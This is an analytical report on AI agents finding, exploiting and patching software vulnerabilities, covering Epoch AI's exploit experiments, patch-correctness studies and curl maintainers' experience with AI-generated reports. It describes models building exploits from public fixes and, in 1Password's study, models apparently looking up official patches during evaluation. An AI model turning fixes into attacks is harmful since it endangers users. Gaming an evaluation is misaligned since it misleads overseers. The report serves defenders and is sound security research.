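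The research group Epoch AI tested whether someone with limited skill and money could do the same using an open-weight model. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises the experiments, which used GLM 5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Security teams have to apply for various levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models (Anthropic, 2026), but anyone can download GLM 5.3. The table compares the results.

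| Target | Model | What the model started from | Working exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Mythos Preview | 40 flaws that it picked from a list of 100 filed in 2024 and 2025 | More than half of the 40 |
| Firefox | Mythos Preview | 18 recent security patches | 8 |
| Windows kernel | Mythos Preview | 21 security patches, without source code | 8 |
| Firefox | GLM 5.3 | Public information about six successive versions | All 6 versions |
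| Chrome | GLM 5.3 | Similar information | None |

The rows for Firefox measure different things for the two models, so they do not show that GLM 5.3 is better. Anthropic counted the patches from which Mythos Preview could build an exploit, which came to 44%. GLM 5.3 could choose among all the fixes available for a version and needed only one complete attack. Real attackers can also choose among fixes and need only one exploit, so a success rate of less than half per patch can still leave almost every release exposed. If each patch independently offered a 44% chance, a release with five security patches would give an attacker at least one exploit about 94% of the time.

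The attacker's goal also differed between the two companies' products. On Windows, Mythos Preview's eight exploits gave a user with few privileges full control of the machine. On Firefox, its exploits ran code of the attacker's choosing. GLM 5.3 had to build a web page that copied a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking anything. Such an attack could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep a person logged in.

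Anthropic's study also found that the company's public models could build some of these exploits with their safeguards switched off, though fewer than Mythos Preview. According to the study, attackers in a real campaign also have to find vulnerable machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, all of which takes time and money.

### The gap before the update arrives

Epoch AI's experiments cover an earlier stage than most work on n-days. Mozilla develops Firefox in public, so security fixes appear in the source code before they reach users in a release. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that Mozilla describes these fixes as ordinary improvements and withholds the details of the flaws. Epoch AI gave GLM 5.3 some simple tools, whatever was public on the day of each release, and an initial instruction to look for fixes that had not yet reached users.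 The model identified the security fixes and chose which ones to use by itself.

It succeeded against every Firefox version that was current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attempt had a limit of 48 hours, and the fastest success took 12 hours. The model fees came to about $1,000 per version. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, which included running preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would also need some of that preparation, but could reuse it for every later version.

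The six successes were not fully independent, because all the attacks on the most recent versions relied on the same unpublished flaw. This second flaw was necessary because Firefox's protections stopped the model from reading the file through the newly fixed flaw alone. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder, so GLM 5.3 may not do as well against the next six versions.

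Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, but they failed. This shows that a well-defended target could resist this model in this setup. It is weaker evidence about attackers in general, who might write better instructions or wait a few weeks for a stronger open-weight model. None of the companies that ran GLM 5.3 for Epoch AI blocked the work, even though little distinguished it from a real attack except the description of the task as a security exercise.

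These results change the race between users and attackers that every security patch starts. For any one machine,

time exposed = time from public fix to installation − time from public fix to working exploit

If the result is negative, the user installs the update before an exploit exists. Suppose a fix becomes public a week before the release that contains it, and a user installs that release at once. If building an exploit takes three weeks, the user is never exposed to it. If it takes two days, the user is exposed for five days, even though the developers and the user act just as quickly as before.

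Developers control only one part of the delay, which is how long a public fix waits for a release. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but Ament and colleagues doubt that this is fast enough when an exploit takes less than two days to build. They recommend keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship and moving it more quickly from test versions to the main release. They also advise against publishing fixes together for flaws that an attacker could combine.

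Users and their employers control the rest of the delay, which is much longer for large organisations. A company that needs months to install an update gains little when the developer saves a few days. The Windows result matters most for those machines, because it shows that hiding the source code no longer reliably gives users extra time after a patch comes out.

Keeping a fix private may also protect less than it used to. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose own agents found an exploit before the public patch was available, after he told them only roughly what the flaw concerned. This is a single case, and the developer knew what to ask for. But open-source projects commonly discuss a flaw internally and with the companies that distribute their software before they release a fix. If a rumour of the flaw is enough for an agent, attackers can start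 building an exploit before there is a patch to study.

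## Automatic patches and how often they are right

When attackers can build exploits in hours, developers have less time to write a patch. Agents can help because they work quickly. The finalists' systems in the AI Cyber Challenge submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. This speed is useful only if the patch removes the flaw, which can be hard to tell.

Suppose the booking program calculates a nightly rate by dividing the price of a stay by the number of nights. It crashes when a guest enters the same date for arrival and departure on the website. An agent makes the website's form refuse identical dates. The reported input no longer crashes the program, and all the existing tests pass. But the program also reads bookings from files that travel agencies send, which never go through the form, and a file with identical dates still crashes it. A correct patch has to change the calculation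 itself, because it accepts a stay of zero nights. A patch that made the calculation refuse any stay shorter than two nights would also be wrong, because it would prevent the crash but reject valid one-night bookings.

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues studied systems that generate candidate patches and test them, and distinguished plausible patches from correct ones. A plausible patch passes the available tests, while a correct patch also removes the cause of the flaw and preserves the program's proper behaviour. The change to the form is plausible, and the two-night minimum is also plausible if no test covers a one-night booking. Lbath and colleagues cite the 2015 study in their definition of a correct patch.

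Counting plausible patches can hide large differences between systems. *CodeMechanic* (2026) describes a repair system for memory errors that, with five attempts per flaw, produced 13.3% more plausible patches than the better of two rivals. When its developers reviewed the plausible patches by hand, they found that CodeMechanic had produced 240% more patches that behaved identically to the human repair than one rival, and 325% more than the other. Matching the human repair is a stricter standard than correctness, since a flaw can have several good fixes, but the stricter standard alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

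Plausible but wrong patches are a particular risk when a program crashes far from the faulty code, because an agent can always add a check where the crash occurs instead of repairing the flaw. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues kept only flaws that developers had repaired in code outside the crash report's list of running functions, so an agent cannot find the likely place for the repair just by following the report.

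### CodeMender, from crash to accepted fix

Google DeepMind built its patching agent, CodeMender, around the problem that a crash report may not show where the mistake is. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a case in which the crash report showed a program writing past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was elsewhere, in how the program tracked nested elements while reading an XML file. CodeMender located the mistake with a debugger and a code search tool, and the final patch changed only a few lines.

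After finding a cause, the agent proposes a change and tests it for regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer do. Its tools include fuzzing and differential testing, which compares how the old and new versions of a program behave. A separate critic, also based on a language model, then examines the differences between the original and changed code. In another of Google's examples, the critic checked whether a rewritten function still did the same job. It found a failure, and the agent used the criticism to correct the patch. Only patches that pass all these checks go to a human researcher, who reviews each one before Google submits it.

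In the six months to October 2025, open-source projects accepted 72 of CodeMender's security fixes, some in programs of up to 4.5 million lines. This is good evidence that the agent can write patches maintainers want, but its success rate is unclear because Popa and Flynn do not say how many patches Google submitted or how many its reviewers rejected.

CodeMender can also rewrite code before anyone has found a flaw in it. Google used it to annotate parts of libwebp, a widely used image library, so that the compiler would insert checks on memory access. A few years earlier, attackers had exploited a memory error in libwebp to break into iPhones. According to Popa and Flynn, the annotations would have made that flaw and most similar ones in the annotated code unexploitable. This kind of repair depends less on diagnosing each flaw correctly, since one check can block many flaws.

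In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in an enrolled C or C++ project, CodeMender now looks for the cause and attaches a patch to the report. The service withholds patches from projects that restrict AI-written code, and any project can opt out. Google also sells CodeMender to companies as a tool that finds flaws, confirms them with simulated exploits and writes fixes, according to Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*.

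The OSS-Fuzz service checks that each patch compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's functional tests. A patch that passes these checks is plausible but not necessarily correct. The evidence that it is correct comes from CodeMender's search for the cause of the crash and from Google's engineers, who still review the proposed patches. Kilian and Ingram call that review a temporary measure for the trial phase. If Google drops it, maintainers will be the first people to judge whether a patch is correct.

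### Merged patches

Maintainers already make that judgment when they decide whether to merge a patch into the program. The best merge record belongs to PortGPT, an open-source agent that backports fixes, meaning it adapts them to older releases that people still use. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux kernel maintainers merged every backport PortGPT's developers submitted. Backporting is easier than writing a new patch in one important respect, because someone has already found the cause and a correct repair. The agent has to fit that repair into code that has changed between releases. The record also covers only the backports that the developers chose to submit.

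Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI, writes new patches for open-source projects. Trail of Bits counted 679 patches around the start of November 2026, of which maintainers had merged 472, or 69%. It listed the other 207 as still open and had no category for refusals, so the count does not show whether maintainers refused any. The merge rate could rise as maintainers accept more of the open patches, even if the quality of the patches stays the same.

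The merge rate also reflects human work as well as the agent's. An engineer from Trail of Bits spends a week on each project, sorts the findings and helps produce the patches. The company quotes one maintainer who wrote that the patches "only needed minor tweaks", so a merged patch may differ from the one submitted. Maintainers merged 37 contributions in the programme's first week, but according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), these included new tests, security tooling and features as well as repairs.

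### Rolled-back patches

OpenAI uses a different measure, the share of fixes later undone, for its Defense Factory, a set of agents that find and fix flaws in the company's own systems. *The defender’s window is closing* says the project grew out of an emergency effort by more than 250 people. Codex wrote all the patches. The agents tried to reproduce each flaw in an isolated copy of the affected service, then tested there whether the patch fixed the flaw without breaking normal behaviour. People reviewed the patches before OpenAI deployed them. The company later rolled back 0.53% of the fixes.

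OpenAI does not state how many fixes there were, but a rollback rate of 0.53% requires at least 187, which would mean one rollback. Based on the 0.53% figure, Lbath and colleagues rate both patching and patch validation at expert correctness from September 2026, the highest rating either task has received on real software.

Merging and rollback measure a patch's correctness at different times, and each misses errors that the other might catch. A merge reflects a maintainer's opinion before the patch reaches users. Maintainers may leave a good patch waiting because they are busy or dislike its style, and they may merge a bad one because they overlooked the same thing as the agent. A rollback reflects problems found after deployment. Rollbacks are good at exposing patches that break a service, because users complain, but they often miss patches that leave a flaw open, because everything appears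 to work until someone exploits the flaw. For this reason, OpenAI would probably never have rolled back the change to the booking form.

Published merge and rollback rates don't show how many patches are correct. Suppose maintainers receive 100 patches, merge 70 and later undo one. The merge rate is 70% and the rollback rate is 1.4%. But if six of the other 69 merged patches leave another route to the flaw and nobody notices, only 63 of the 70, or 90%, are correct. Some of the 30 unmerged patches may be correct too.

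The Defense Factory's low rollback rate is therefore strong evidence that its patches rarely caused visible damage, but weaker evidence that they removed the flaws. OpenAI has begun retesting fixes after deployment, which is a more direct check. The retests showed that some merged patches had not reached all of the company's machines. OpenAI has not published the share of deployed fixes that failed a retest. Retesting requires a way to trigger the original flaw, and the company reproduced only 19.5% of its findings in a running system.

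### Six difficult flaws

The password-manager company 1Password got a much less favourable result in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, published in August 2026 and updated in October. Its researchers tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six recently disclosed flaws in programs including the Linux kernel and Chrome. They chose flaws that were too recent for the models to have learned the fixes in training, and whose complete repair required changes in several files, functions or paths through the code.

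Each model wrote 540 patches for each flaw. The researchers varied the working environment and the accuracy of the advice in the prompt, which sometimes gave the wrong cause or the wrong direction for a fix. They excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model had apparently looked up the official patch. The table shows the results for the other 6,080. Its breakdown of failures comes from TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

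| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left at least one way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Removed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. The models produced clean fixes 31% of the time when given carefully checked, correct advice, and 15% of the time when given incorrect advice. They did much worse with a wrong diagnosis, but even a correct one usually did not lead to a clean fix.

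More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile because they blocked the known route to a dangerous operation without making the operation itself safe. In one program, for example, a component could treat a user's text as instructions. Both models often tried to neutralise particular characters in the text instead of replacing the component with a restricted version, which was the sound repair. According to 1Password's summary page, *Off-by-1 Labs*, 17% of patches fix the underlying flaw robustly.

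An attempt cost $2.11 with GPT-5.5 and $2.81 with Opus 4.8. On average, about one attempt in four produced a clean fix, so each clean fix cost roughly $8 to $11. That excludes the work of checking which patches are clean, which is a bigger burden than the money for a busy maintainer.

GPT-5.5 repairs more than 80% of the flaws in PatchEval, so its weak performance here is due in large part to the choice of tasks. 1Password selected flaws that need coordinated changes and deliberately gave some misleading advice. It used the models' default settings and cost limits, and acknowledges feedback that these may have held the agents back. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* adds that the study did not include newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol. The 26% is best read as the result for hard flaws under ordinary working conditions in mid-2026. Clean-fix rates also varied widely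 across the six flaws, so another six could have produced a very different average.

A more serious problem is that the two models under test also graded the patches, and their grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. In the Linux case, the official fix used as the answer key contained a small counting error, which the kernel's maintainers corrected in their next change. The models repeated this error in 248 of 783 patches, and the graders caught it in only 24 of those. The researchers recorded these weaknesses in their own paper, and flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post about the August version, draws attention to them.

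The evidence does not support the post's accusation of disinformation against 1Password, since the researchers disclosed these problems themselves. But the errors do make the published results overstate how well the models did on two of the six programs. Counting the other 224 patches as adding a flaw would raise the share of patches that added one from 4.5% to about 8%. Graders also passed many Chrome patches that had moved the flaw to another part of the code. Nobody has shown whether the grading errors on the other four programs overstate or understate the models' performance.

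1Password also did not have human developers repair the same flaws for comparison. The kernel maintainers' first fix contained an error too, and flyingpenguin describes a similar case in the web server freenginx. Its maintainers replaced a Trail of Bits patch with their own, and their version let an outsider crash the server. Two cases are too few to estimate a human error rate, but the freenginx case shows that an unmerged patch is not necessarily worse than the one a maintainer prefers.

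### Repairs that add new flaws

An agent can also create a vulnerability while fixing something unrelated to security. *Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) looked for such cases in SWE-bench, a collection of ordinary bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. It compared patches by two language models and four agents with the changes human developers made for the same requests.

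The researchers ran three static-analysis tools on the code before and after each patch and counted only new warnings. To reduce false alarms, they kept only files in which at least two tools had found something, and one researcher then inspected each finding. The table gives the flaws that remained. Only the developers and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, have results for the full collection, because running the others on it would have cost too much.

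| Who wrote the patches | Requests | New flaws | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 21,294 | 135 | 131 |
| Developers | 21,294 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 | 2,294 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenHands | 2,294 | 44 | 11 |
| SWE-agent | 2,294 | 4 | 4 |
| AutoCodeRover | 2,294 | 3 | 3 |
| HoneyComb | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |
| Developers | 2,294 | 2 | 2 |

On the full collection, Llama 3.3 added about 11 times as many flaws as the developers. It added flaws in only 0.6% of requests, but a company that merged thousands of such patches would end up with dozens of flaws. In one case, the model was asked to strengthen the way a program protects stored passwords, and it wrote a simpler, weaker method instead of improving the existing one. Such a patch would probably pass ordinary tests, because users could still log in.

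On the smaller set, three of the four agents and GPT-5.4 nano came close to the developers' count of flaws, and differences of one or two are not meaningful. OpenHands had many more, but 35 of its 44 flaws came from three requests, one of which produced a change of more than 500,000 lines. The tools also flagged many scripts and packages that OpenHands left behind while working, but Sajadi and colleagues excluded these. Anyone reviewing the 500,000-line patch would first have had to separate the repair from the leftover files.

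Llama 3.3 introduced flaws mostly when responding to bug reports that lacked example code, a description of the expected behaviour or steps to reproduce the problem. New flaws were also more common in patches that changed more files. These are associations, and difficult requests may lead to both larger patches and mistakes. They still give reviewers an easy way to decide which patches to read most closely.

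The models are also old or small. Three of the four agents ran on versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025, and none solved more than 34% of the requests. The flaw counts are minimums, since static analysis misses many kinds of flaw. The study still shows that a project needs security checks on every AI-written change, including changes unrelated to security.

### Models as judges of patches

Human review is slow, so several systems have a model judge patches before people do. CodeMender uses a critic, and EviRepair uses a reviewer that cannot see the patching agent's reasoning. Lbath and colleagues cite a benchmark of real security fixes that the company Mobb published in June 2026. On that benchmark, a model's verdicts agreed with a careful human reading in 85% of cases.

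Whether 85% is good depends on the patches. If 85% of them were correct, a judge that approved everything would agree with the human just as often and catch no errors at all. A more useful calculation gives the share of approved patches that are correct. If *p* is the share of all patches that are correct, and the judge reaches the right verdict with probability *a* on good and bad patches alike, then

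share of approved patches that are correct = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

If a judge is right 85% of the time and 80% of the patches it reviews are correct, 96% of those it approves will be correct. If only 26% are correct, as in 1Password's study, the figure falls to 67%. In both cases, the judge also rejects 15% of the correct patches. Such a judge is useful for filtering easy repairs but cannot replace a person for hard ones.

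The calculation also assumes that the judge spots every kind of error equally well, which 1Password's experience contradicts. Its graders agreed with people about two-thirds of the time overall but caught fewer than a tenth of the patches that repeated the kernel error. They were using a faulty answer key, and they were the same models that had written the patches. A judge is least useful when it tends to miss the same mistakes that the writer makes. Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that some automated review will be unavoidable as the volume of code grows, but that the reviewing tool should preferably be different from the one that wrote the code.

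In its response to 1Password's study, Anthropic recommended verifying patches by running the patched program instead of inspecting the code, with human experts as the final reviewers. How well this works depends largely on which inputs the judge tries. For the booking program, a judge would discover the problem with the travel agencies' files by trying other ways of entering a booking, but not by only rerunning the reported crash.

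### Why patching came later and has weaker evidence

According to Lbath and colleagues, AI agents first found real flaws without human intervention, with most results correct, in June 2025. Patching and patch validation reached the same level in October 2025. These dates are only weak evidence that repair is harder for agents than discovery.

The June date for discovery is based on XBOW's own account of its HackerOne reports, which its staff reviewed before submission. Without that account, the discovery date would be August, two months before the October date for patching. The October date is based on CodeMender, PortGPT and an agent from the company depthfirst that wrote a fix for the networking library Netty. These are the dates when evidence was published, and evidence about patches takes longer to produce because a maintainer has to review and merge them. The AI Cyber Challenge finalists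 had also patched dozens of planted flaws without human help by August 2025, but the survey treats planted flaws as benchmark evidence.

The gap is much wider for expert correctness, at 13 months. Agents reached that standard in August 2025 for discovery but not until September 2026 for patching. Lbath and colleagues think this probably reflects how seldom anyone reports whether patches are correct. Patches that models wrote under closer human direction had already reached the standard by mid-2025, so agents may have been able to reach it before September 2026.

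In the survey, independent parties have confirmed the best results for discovery and validation at most levels of access. The best patching results come from developers' reports with details that outsiders can check, while the best patch validation results rest mostly on developers' word. For open-weight models, Lbath and colleagues could only infer that unaided patching works on real software. They based this on a benchmark score and the fact that PortGPT can run on such models.

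Checking a patch takes more work than checking that a flaw is real, because the reviewer has to understand the cause, look for other ways to trigger the flaw and know which behaviour users rely on. The builders of patching systems also have little reason to count failed patches. They can announce the number of merged fixes without saying how many patches they discarded, and a merged patch that leaves a flaw open may look like a success for years.

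If about 7% of human security fixes are incomplete, as in the study of 4,080 fixes, an agent would have to remove the flaw completely about 93% of the time to match human performance. By the usual statistical conventions, it would take about 630 patches to show that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time falls short of that standard. One person needed a week to check a single agent's patches for the AI Cyber Challenge's 63 flaws. At one patch per flaw, checking 630 patches would take about ten weeks of expert work for each agent, and a newer model would probably have replaced the one under test by then.

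## What maintainers and vendors report

Outside research studies, maintainers do most of the checking of agents' findings. They decide whether a report is correct, whether the flaw matters and whether a proposed patch belongs in the program, and many do this in their spare time. Their accounts show how useful the findings are to them and how much work the findings create.

### curl's two floods of reports

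Stenberg estimates that curl, his program for transferring data, has about 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and servers. The project began paying rewards for vulnerability reports in April 2019, and by January 2026 it had confirmed 87 vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. The project received 185 reports that year, according to Michigan Public's *How AI is getting better at finding security holes* (2026), so at most nine were valid.

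curl stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg gave three reasons in his blog post *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). People were sending AI-generated reports that were wrong, the other reports had got worse too, and many reporters would argue at length for a finding but not help to fix it. He suspected that the money attracted bad reports, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid rewards and saw no comparable rise in bad reports.

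AI was also producing some of the project's best findings. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 17 October 2025 that the maintainers had finished going through 809 possible problems from the tools of two companies, ZeroPath and Aisle. They confirmed and fixed about 15%. In his email of 13 December, he wrote that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. The difference in quality probably came from who used the tools. ZeroPath and Aisle worked with the maintainers for months, while an anonymous reporter lost almost nothing by sending a bad report and might win a reward.

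Reports fell after the rewards ended, but only for a few weeks. In *The pressure*, a post from May 2026, Stenberg says a second flood of reports began around March, and this time they were good. More than one arrived each day, twice the rate of 2025 and four or five times that of 2024. He was spending nearly all his working time on them, and his wife had raised concerns about his hours for the first time. Stenberg explained on daniel.haxx.se that the project closed its reporting form for part of the summer and delayed its next release by two weeks.

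In September an Anthropic researcher found the first high-severity vulnerability in curl since 2023, using OSS Scanner, the company's tool for finding flaws in open-source projects. The curl team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward. That release, on 14 October, also fixed 21 less serious vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

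A week later, in *ignore the slop*, Stenberg wrote that invalid AI reports had practically disappeared since spring. The new problem was "high volume, high quality". The project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, and he believed that all of them had involved AI.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities

Maintainers can agree that nearly all the reports in a batch describe real bugs and still reject most of them as vulnerabilities. In early November, OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts. They accepted five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others were not bugs at all. The last report was backwards, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described.

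The scanner's precision was therefore 91% if any real problem counts as correct, but 11% if only vulnerabilities do. Lbath and colleagues use the second measure for their correctness scale, and the batch falls below the lowest passing grade, partly because curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. The distinction matters in practice because the maintainers can fix an ordinary bug when they have time, whereas a vulnerability needs a security advisory and a CVE record, and companies that use curl may have to respond to it.

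Mythos Preview had made the same mistake in May, when its first report on curl listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, the maintainers accepted one as a vulnerability, of low severity. They judged another to be an ordinary bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers. A security engineer from Trail of Bits, probably using OpenAI's models, then spent a week on curl and reported 22 issues. The maintainers had confirmed one of these as a vulnerability when Stenberg wrote his email of 12 June 2026.

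An agent can prove that a program does something odd by making it happen. Whether the behaviour breaks a security rule depends on what the documentation promises and how people use the program, and a crash shows neither. Stenberg complains that agents now find strange combinations of options that no real application is likely to use. He adds that human reporters also overrate their findings, so the problem did not begin with AI.

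The flood of reports still led to many fixes. By late November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as its reward programme had produced in almost seven years. Almost all were of low or medium severity. Stenberg has said he may withdraw curl from OSS Scanner if its findings stay as trivial as the November batch, although the tool found the serious flaw in September.

### How typical is curl?

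According to Lbath and colleagues, 97% of reports were confirmed at wolfSSL, a company that makes an encryption library, compared with 5% at curl. The curl figure covers everyone who wrote to the project in 2025, when it still offered money. The wolfSSL figure comes from an October 2026 post about an Anthropic security initiative, so it probably covers reports from a careful sender using much better models. The comparison shows how widely the quality of reports can vary, but it doesn't show that wolfSSL has more flaws or more generous reviewers.

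The companies also have more resources for responding to reports than volunteer projects do. wolfSSL says it fixes a reported flaw in 36 hours on average. It has staff, paying customers and its own AI-powered analysis tools, Fenrir and Skoll. A volunteer who maintains a small library alone could receive equally accurate reports and leave them unread for months.

Maintainers' accounts are good evidence about what maintainers observe directly, such as how many reports arrive, how many they accept and how long the work takes. The accounts are weaker evidence about software in general, because the best-known ones come from prominent, active projects, and a neglected program may have nobody to write one. Decades of testing have removed many of the easier flaws from curl, for example, which may explain why agents now find mostly minor ones there.

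Linux kernel maintainers told NPR, in a story that Michigan Public carried, that the reports they received improved in early 2026 much as curl's did, so the improvement in quality seems general. It is less clear whether the flood of invalid reports in 2025 was also general, since curl had received more reports, and more bad ones, than comparable projects.

### Owners who search their own code

Maintainers and vendors who run an agent on their own code do not have to assess reports from outsiders. Their developers know which behaviour is intentional and can fix a flaw as soon as they confirm it. In May 2026, Mozilla described how it used Mythos Preview to harden Firefox, and Google's Chrome security team published an account of its own work in July. Lbath and colleagues cite both, along with Microsoft's security updates, as evidence that the three companies shipped fixes for their own code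 at many times their earlier rate. They note that this measures fixes shipped, not vulnerabilities remaining.

Chrome's bug tracker gives some idea of how quickly a well-staffed team can fix flaws. In 2026, the team fixed flaws reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days, depending on the period, compared with 50 days from 2020 to 2023. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Those reports may have included better proofs or come from senders the team already trusted, so the difference does not show that AI-found flaws are easier to fix.

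curl's maintainers searched their own code too, with tools from Aisle, ZeroPath and OpenAI. Over eight to ten months, this work led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes and about a dozen published vulnerabilities. The project also has AI tools review proposed changes before it accepts them. Stenberg finds human reviewers much better overall, but the tools often spot a problem after the humans have run out of objections.

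Lbath and colleagues infer that using AI to find flaws helps most when the people doing it can also fix them. The vendors' results support this, but Google and Mozilla also have large paid security teams and had early access to capable models. The maintainer of a small project could have the same agent and still lack the time to act on its findings.

### How many reports lead to a fix

Lbath and colleagues also compared how often reports led to fixes across nine sets. They distinguish curated reports, which a finder selects and follows up individually, from reports that a finder sends to outside maintainers in bulk. Three sets predate the use of language models: those from OSS-Fuzz, Google's human research team Project Zero, and syzbot, which reports crashes that automatic fuzzing finds in the Linux kernel.

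| Programme | Period or date of count | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Built into the owner's work** | | | | |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 2021 | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| **Curated** | | | | |
| Project Zero | 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| **Bulk** | | | | |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 2019 to 2023 | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
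| Patch the Planet | November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a firm | November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on HackerOne | June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of the curated reports and 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. Lbath and colleagues point out that the programmes also differ in the software they examine and in the validity, severity and age of their reports. Because of these differences, the table cannot establish that finders should send fewer reports and follow up each one, though that may be good advice.

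The age of the reports could explain much of the gap. Some of Project Zero's reports were three years old when they were counted in February 2022, whereas many of Anthropic's were only weeks or months old. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's figures for 22 May, when it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and 97 (6%) had been patched. If the two Anthropic rows in the table do not overlap, the company had reported 5,087 flaws by November and maintainers had fixed 629 (12%). The share fixed doubled in under six months, but the number of unfixed flaws roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460, because Anthropic reported flaws faster than maintainers could fix them.

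XBOW's 130 fixes are 12% of all the reports it sent, but that total includes duplicates and rejected reports, which nobody would fix. The fixes are about 30% of the 433 reports that companies had accepted as genuine and new.

Anthropic's two rows make a somewhat better comparison because the sender is the same. Maintainers fixed a quarter of the reports that an outside firm had reviewed and a twentieth of those Anthropic sent directly. Review probably helped by removing weak reports, but the direct reports may also be newer or less serious, so review may not account for the whole fivefold difference.

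Bulk reporting covers very different arrangements. Patch the Planet assigns an engineer to each project and supplies many of the patches. The November batch from OSS Scanner reached curl as a single email with 45 claims, but curl had asked for the scan, and its maintainers dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems within weeks. A large batch can get a good response if the recipient has agreed to it and has people to work on it. syzbot's record shows that the usual response to bulk reports was poor well before language models were finding flaws.

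### When several people find the same flaw

In coordinated disclosure, an embargo is the agreed period of secrecy before a flaw is published. If others rediscover 5.7% of secret flaws in a year, as the older estimate has it, the chance that someone else will find a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%.

In a case from October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the disclosure embargo ended, according to Lbath and colleagues. The attackers may have found the flaw themselves or heard about it from someone who knew. Either way, most users had no warning that attacks were under way.

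The single case and XBOW's duplicates, which made up 23% of its closed reports, suggest that the true rediscovery rate is higher than 1.4% for software that many agents are searching at once. However, one case is not enough to replace the 1.4% figure, and XBOW's duplicates do not give a rediscovery rate for secret flaws because rewards draw many people to the same targets.

The Linux kernel's maintainers have changed their rules and now ask people to treat a bug found with a language model as already public. They probably reason that anyone with a similar model could find the same bug, so secrecy would delay the repair without keeping the bug from attackers. This makes more sense for flaws that a widely available model finds easily than for the hundreds of kernel flaws that GPT-6 Cyber exploited and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Publishing those early could tell attackers about flaws that their own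 models would have missed.

curl adopted a more limited version of public reporting for a different reason. Since 26 October, it has asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Stenberg's posts on the change, which include *Scrutinize our assessments*, present it as a way to survive the overload. More people can help judge a public report and check that the fix covers similar mistakes. Researchers with AI tools already search each new set of curl fixes for anything the maintainers overlooked, and he would rather have that scrutiny before a release than after it.

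He concedes that attackers get slightly more time to exploit these flaws, since a report may be public for weeks before users receive the fix. The policy limits the danger by keeping flaws rated high or critical private. But it relies on the maintainers recognising those flaws early, and first impressions of severity can be wrong, as OpenAI's tests on known Firefox issues showed. Agents can also combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

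*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes an older dispute about secrecy between security practitioners who published flaws to force owners to act and vendors who wanted to coordinate privately. At curl and the Linux kernel, the owners themselves are now asking for openness.

### Who should write the patches?

Stenberg wants people who report flaws to do more of the work that follows. He advises them to begin with a short explanation in their own words and to include a program that reproduces the problem and a patch, even if the patch is only 80% complete. He also wants companies that build products on curl to buy support contracts, so that the project can pay more developers. Lbath and colleagues similarly advise finders to send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix, and funders to put more money into review and patches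 than into further findings, though they acknowledge that the records do not show whether this advice works.

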